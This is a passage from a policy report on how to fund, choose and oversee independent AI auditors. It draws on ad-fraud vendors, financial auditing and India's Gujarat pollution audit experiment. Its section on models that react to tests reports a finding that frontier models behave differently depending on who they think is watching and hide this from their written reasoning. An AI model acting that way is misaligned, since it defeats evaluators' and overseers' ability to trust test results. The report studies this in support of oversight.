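More acquisitions are likely if small evaluators remain short of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable". Large firms also have an advantage in testing because they can use the same laboratories and accreditations for many products. The Illinois law discourages developers from buying evaluators, since a developer cannot use an auditor in which it has a financial interest. The prediction will have failed if most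 specialist evaluators are still independent in 2030 and new ones have entered the market.

### Shared standards will attract political attacks

This is the weakest of the six predictions, because it rests mainly on GARM and the rating organisations that the FTC investigated. Leicht gives reasons to expect something similar in AI. Many prominent evaluators get money from the same donors as the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so opponents can say that these groups are lobbying to create work for their sister organisations.

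A similar conflict of interest has already arisen. Dan Hendrycks was involved both in drafting SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI testing. The conflict was later resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill.

A standard probably provokes a serious attack only if it makes politically disputed judgments and costs a powerful company money. Electrical safety standards, for example, seldom provoke attacks. The prediction would fail if a shared AI standard caused several large developers to lose business and nobody sued the people who wrote it or opened a political investigation of them.

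### Disasters are too rare and too large for a guarantee

The vendor cases may be a poor guide to the worst AI risks. Riskified's guarantee works because losses are frequent, quickly discovered, traceable to one decision and small enough for the company to pay. A disaster caused by a frontier model might meet none of these conditions.

Take two invented evaluators. Disaster follows 1 in 1,000 of the models that the careful one approves and 1 in 100 of those that the careless one approves. After 20 approvals, the chance of a clean record is

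- 0.999^20, or 98 per cent, for the careful evaluator;
- 0.99^20, or 82 per cent, for the careless one.

A customer can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which evaluator it has hired. The careless evaluator would have to approve 69 models before it was more likely than not to have caused a disaster. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could reveal bad work sooner, but only if companies report them.

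An evaluator also could not pay for the damage. If a disaster costs $100 billion, each approval by the careless evaluator causes an expected $1 billion of harm. An evaluator with $10 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $100,000, or one ten-thousandth of the expected harm. A guarantee would therefore give it very little reason to be careful.

Everyday AI errors fit the conditions much better. When a shop's AI agent promises refunds that the shop doesn't owe, the losses are small and soon visible. Tracing them is harder because, as Fathom points out, the law has hardly settled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system should pay when an approved system causes harm. The fraud guarantee is therefore a reasonable template for insuring ordinary AI products, but not for checking whether an AI model could help someone start a pandemic.

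### Few developers and few evaluators

Unlike DoubleVerify, an auditor of frontier developers could not easily absorb the loss of any one customer, so the DSA audits are a better comparison than the advertising cases. Specialist AI evaluators are also scarce, and probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety, according to Brundage and colleagues.

This scarcity may protect evaluators a little. X could replace its auditor with another large firm, but a developer that needs people who understand frontier models has fewer evaluators to choose from. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. This protection will disappear if laws allow less specialised firms to do the same job.

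### Evaluators who don't work for profit

Most of the vendors in the seven cases were businesses, but much of the capacity to test frontier models belongs to non-profits such as METR and to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In testing before release, the two government bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

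Non-profit status alone does not make an evaluator independent, since TRUSTe was a non-profit when it skipped its first reviews. But TRUSTe's income came mainly from the websites it certified. An evaluator that has other income and doesn't need special access can be much more independent. Buck says that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence.

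Mission-driven evaluators may also have a different bias from the vendors, who mostly had reasons to report too few problems. An evaluator that wants attention has a reason to emphasise frightening problems. Leicht argues that a dangerous behaviour seen in 1 per cent of tests makes almost as good a headline as one seen in half of them. Developers can benefit from frightening results too, because a model that seems capable of hacking or scheming also seems powerful. They can feature these results in their own reports and give more access to the evaluators who produce them.

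Some critics think that even honest evaluations help developers. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that they shift the burden of proof, so that evaluators have to show a model is dangerous instead of companies having to show it is safe. Leicht, writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, worried that companies were releasing models despite alarming results, and that everyone would get used to ignoring such results. Developers have fixed problems after government tests, so the results aren't always ignored, but companies still decide which findings to act on.

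### Models that react to the test

In August 2026 the non-profit evaluator Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and that newer models no longer reveal this in their written reasoning, according to Krywko. The average effect was small, but it means a buyer cannot easily tell whether a model that does well in a test will behave the same way afterwards.

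Fraudsters also adapt their bots to get past detectors, so advertising offers a partial precedent. But an advertiser hires a vendor to catch fraudsters, whereas an AI evaluator may have to guard against the product its own client is selling, even when the client is honest.

### What moderation can still teach

Moderation is a service for the platform, so it may seem an odd guide to assurance. Only the prediction about who will buy evaluators draws on moderation, and only partly. Moderation is more relevant to AI testers who work privately for a developer, because the developer sets their task and judges the result, as Facebook did with its moderators.

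Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, two jobs that people often combine. Generating facts means producing new evidence, such as by testing whether a model can write malware. Analysing evidence means judging what the available facts imply about the risk, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the important facts during the most dangerous period of AI development, and companies to report the rest.

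If Buck is right, much of AI assurance will depend on evidence that the developer collected. TRUSTe had the same weakness when it relied on websites' descriptions of themselves. A skilled analyst can spot contradictions in a developer's evidence, but may have no way to know if the developer left out a test it ran.

### Is financial auditing a better precedent?

Many people in the field would compare AI assurance to financial auditing rather than to trust and safety. Fathom calls financial auditing "perhaps the closest analogy", and the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms. *Financial Assurance*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), judges the American system "relatively effective". Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on it to argue for compulsory AI audits by professionals under government oversight.

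They have a good case. Accountants regularly examine secret information and publish conclusions that outside investors use. The audited company usually pays for this work, which shows that the auditee-pays model can support a large and useful profession.

But accountants work within institutions that AI auditors mostly lack. The US Congress passed federal securities laws in 1933 and 1934, and almost seventy years later, after the energy company Enron collapsed, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Until AI has comparable institutions, its auditors will work in conditions closer to those of the trust and safety vendors.

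Financial auditing has had similar failures. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Inspectors have since repeatedly criticised audit firms for box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues add that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, which is a serious limitation if a developer wants to hide something.

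Financial auditing also differs from AI assurance in that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books, while an AI system can change after the audit and give different answers to the same question. Accounting firms carried out most of the DSA audits of technology companies. They readily failed platforms on specific duties, but their work on vaguer risks was shallow. Financial auditing is a good guide to what AI assurance could become under strong oversight, but the vendor cases are a better guide to the years before that oversight exists.

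### Do scandals exaggerate how often vendors fail?

Journalists and researchers write about vendors that fail, so the best-documented cases are likely to be worse than average. Suppose 10 of 100 vendors do bad work, and reporters write about half of the bad vendors but only 1 in 45 of the good ones. Five of the seven vendors they cover would be bad, although only 10 per cent of all vendors are.

The seven cases therefore cannot show what share of AI evaluators will do poor work. Successful checking is also easy to overlook. Manufacturers put the mark of UL, an American product-testing organisation, on 22 billion products a year, and hardly anyone writes about the ones that work safely.

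Some of the evidence, however, comes from studies that did not start from a known failure. The New York emissions study found lenient checking, and Edelman's comparison of websites found untrustworthy certificate holders. KPMG's counts of DSA audits are more encouraging, since they show that auditors do give negative conclusions to paying clients.

Judging vendors by their scandals can also make them look better than they are, because people hear only about failures that someone was able to detect. For example, Adalytics' brand safety study left out Reddit, so the ads there caused no scandal, regardless of whether they ran in better or worse places than the ads on Fandom.

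## Ways of choosing and paying AI auditors

The strongest evidence that auditors report more honestly when their clients cannot choose or pay them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to buy a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, subject to some formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten for platform audits in the EU.

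In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in two industrial regions. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new audit rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes.

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept.
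2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take all the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

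If one in five visits is re-checked at random, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of having none of them re-checked.

### False readings and real pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules. The table gives the results for particulate matter (soot and dust). "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

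| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules: just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules apparently made up readings that were within the legal limit but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

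Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants affect it strongly. When the researchers capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

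Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalised plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was just above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected a punishment. An honest AI audit that only the developer's own directors read might change the developer's behaviour much less.

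### Which change deserves the credit?

Nobody can tell from this experiment which of the new rules worked, because the researchers applied them all to the same plants. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random.

They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checks the readings. Re-checks alone are weak if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor cannot measure properly if the fee is too low. A government that copied only the lottery might therefore not get the same results.

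In January 2015 Gujarat introduced the package's random assignment and fixed fees, but it had still not begun the on-site re-checks in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funded the study, suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of August 2025 also assign environmental auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. Repeat audits seem to be the easiest part to leave out, perhaps because they cost money and embarrass auditors.

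AI audits would be harder to re-check than pollution readings. A second evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack if the developer has kept the same version of the model. Nobody can re-measure a judgement that a company's safety plan is adequate, though another expert can review the reasoning.

### Rewarding auditors without knowing which are good

Gujarat's re-checks revealed which auditors were accurate, but a government that pays for AI audits may not be able to tell. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to model this problem with one government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies.

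1. The government announces how it will reward auditors.
2. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tests. Before any reward, a careful auditor loses 1 unit of money and a careless one breaks even. In the main example, the careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and the careless one never does.
3. Each company sees how good its auditor is, then decides whether to develop AI safely. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast and is more likely to win the market, but it runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If an auditor catches it, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe company.

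A flat subsidy doesn't help, because both kinds of auditor receive it and the careless one still earns 1 unit more. The government could instead pay a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company, which Bova calls an "adversarial incentive". Or it could use a "vigilant incentive", paying every auditor 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table shows what each auditor earns.

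| What companies do | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Vigilant: careful auditor | Vigilant: careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Companies that expect a careful auditor behave well, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses its investment. Auditors then become careless, and companies cut corners again. A bigger bounty does not solve this, because there is still nobody to catch. The vigilant incentive lets a careful auditor keep its payment for deterring bad behaviour and makes a careless one return it.

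The top row shows a weakness in the vigilant incentive. If every company acts safely whatever its auditor does, a careless auditor earns more than a careful one. Some auditors then stop investing, and unsafe companies can return. In Bova's simulations, many but not all auditors become careful.

The government also has to monitor AI incidents to find the unsafe companies that auditors missed, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to buy from auditors. The model matches companies with auditors, so it leaves out the possibility that companies shop for a lenient one. Its benefits are weaker with about 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a problem for frontier AI. When the risk is low, good auditors can slow useful work for little gain.

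The model's numbers are assumptions, so it cannot predict how well a real scheme would work. But it does give a good reason not to pay AI auditors by the number of faults they find.

### Making insurers responsible

Several American proposals would let developers choose their auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). OpenAI's proposal would also have developers hire their own auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's the weakest of three proposals at separating the builder from the tester, because it lacks a government-licensed group of evaluators with rules on financial independence.

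Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), thinks licensing IVOs is not enough. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares them to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but only if it had enough experts to check their judgements. Weil argues that a government with those experts would have much less reason to use private verifiers at all.

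This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because re-checking a sample takes fewer experts than doing every audit. In Gujarat, the colleges re-measured only one reading in five.

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer itself or hire an evaluator, which it could dismiss for poor work. The developer would pay for the assessment through its premium. A developer could switch to a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for any harm it failed to foresee. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging AI models.

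UL, the product-testing organisation, began in a similar way in 1894, when fire insurers backed it because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. An AI system, however, can harm people who never bought it, for instance by attacking another company's computers.

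Insurance, like the guarantees that fraud-prevention vendors sell, works poorly for rare disasters. Weil accepts this and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and public officials to oversee the most extreme risks. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Members would have a financial reason to notice a reckless competitor, but they could also agree on lenient standards for everyone.

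### A clearinghouse or a common fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to Gujarat's, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Companies would pay for the auditors through an opt-in fee. The government would oversee audit firms directly through the clearinghouse, which, since it grants accreditation, could presumably also withdraw it from a bad auditor.

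The developer can no longer reject a strict auditor, as long as it cannot leave the scheme. If joining is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result may opt out, and a clearinghouse that needs the developer's fees may try to please it. Making the fee compulsory for the largest developers would mostly solve this problem.

In an article for Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a voluntary fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, and donors could add to this. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

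The fund would also rotate assessors and give them a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The article also mentions the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews each piece of work. This review would be weaker than Gujarat's re-checks if both people work for the same firm. The fund could stop hiring a poor assessor, but it could not force a developer to give assessors access unless the developer had agreed to that.

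### Evaluators inside the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology also lists a proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. This mainly solves the problem of access, because someone who works in the building can follow a model through training and hear about a failed test before anyone writes a report.

Embedding evaluators at a developer leaves open who hires them. If the developer appoints and pays them, it can also remove them. A regulator or fund could appoint and pay them instead, with a rule that the developer needs the regulator's consent to remove one. The FTC's order on WPP already has a similar rule for dismissing the monitor.

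Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk of cultural capture, and a second evaluator outside the company could repeat a sample of the tests.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who re-checks? | Who can dismiss the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lottery | Central pool | Engineering colleges | Regulator, by withdrawing the certificate |
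| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, through its premium | Nobody routinely, but the insurer pays claims | Insurer |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Clearinghouse, through its oversight of audit firms | Presumably the clearinghouse |
| Common fund | Fund | AI companies and donors | A second assessor | Fund |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer or an outside body | Developer or an outside body | Nobody, unless the scheme adds a check | Developer, unless a rule prevents it |

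### Objections and replies

#### Too few experts

A lottery is of little use if only two or three firms can test a frontier model. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. It supports the FRONTIER Act and predicts that the act will attract engineers and security researchers to independent verification.

Assigning auditors can help even when only two firms are qualified, because its main purpose is to stop the developer from threatening to hire the other firm. Better pay would attract more firms. In Gujarat, where the new fee was nearly double the old one, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support new assessors with grants and competitions. Training people to test frontier models will still take years, so the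 first schemes may have to assign specialists to the hardest tests and general audit firms to the rest.

#### Confidentiality

A developer may reasonably object to showing its secrets to an outsider, especially one who also works for a competitor. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis, which let an assessor run tests without taking the model away. Accreditation could include security checks. The developer could also have the right to reject an assigned auditor for a stated conflict of interest, as a party in a lawsuit can challenge a juror. If it could reject auditors for any reason, it could again shop for a lenient one.

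#### Cost to small developers

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. AI audits will cost far more, and a high flat fee could keep small companies out. A fee based on spending avoids this. At 0.05 per cent, a company that spends $100 million on AI development would pay $50,000.

Insurance could be harder on small companies. Weil argues that a developer that cannot afford its premium should slow down or change course, because the premium reflects the risk it creates. But Weil expects insurers to charge more when a risk is unclear, and a new company has no record to show them. Limiting the requirement to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would, reduces this problem but does not help a small company that builds something dangerous.

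#### Slower releases

An assigned auditor needs time to learn how a developer works, so assigning one only when a model is ready delays the release. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields such as finance, where learning a client's books is expensive. In AI, a longer assignment would let the auditor start before the model was finished, but it would also give the auditor and developer more time to become friendly.

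Under Weil's proposal, the insurer would reassess the developer for a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights. Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy without a new audit.

#### Capture of the central body

A body that assigns every auditor is an obvious target for anyone who wants lenient audits. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring together the common fund's founding members and provide its first money. The developers might then influence who runs the fund. The clearinghouse depends on the government instead, and its proponents say that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. The FTC's treatment of groups that rate news sites suggests how officials might use their power over a clearinghouse.

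Gujarat's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a particular plant. If an AI clearinghouse did the same, and the draw were truly random, someone who captured the clearinghouse could not steer a friendly auditor to a friendly company. They could still remove strict auditors from the accredited list or cancel the re-checks, so the clearinghouse should have to publish both the list and the re-check results.
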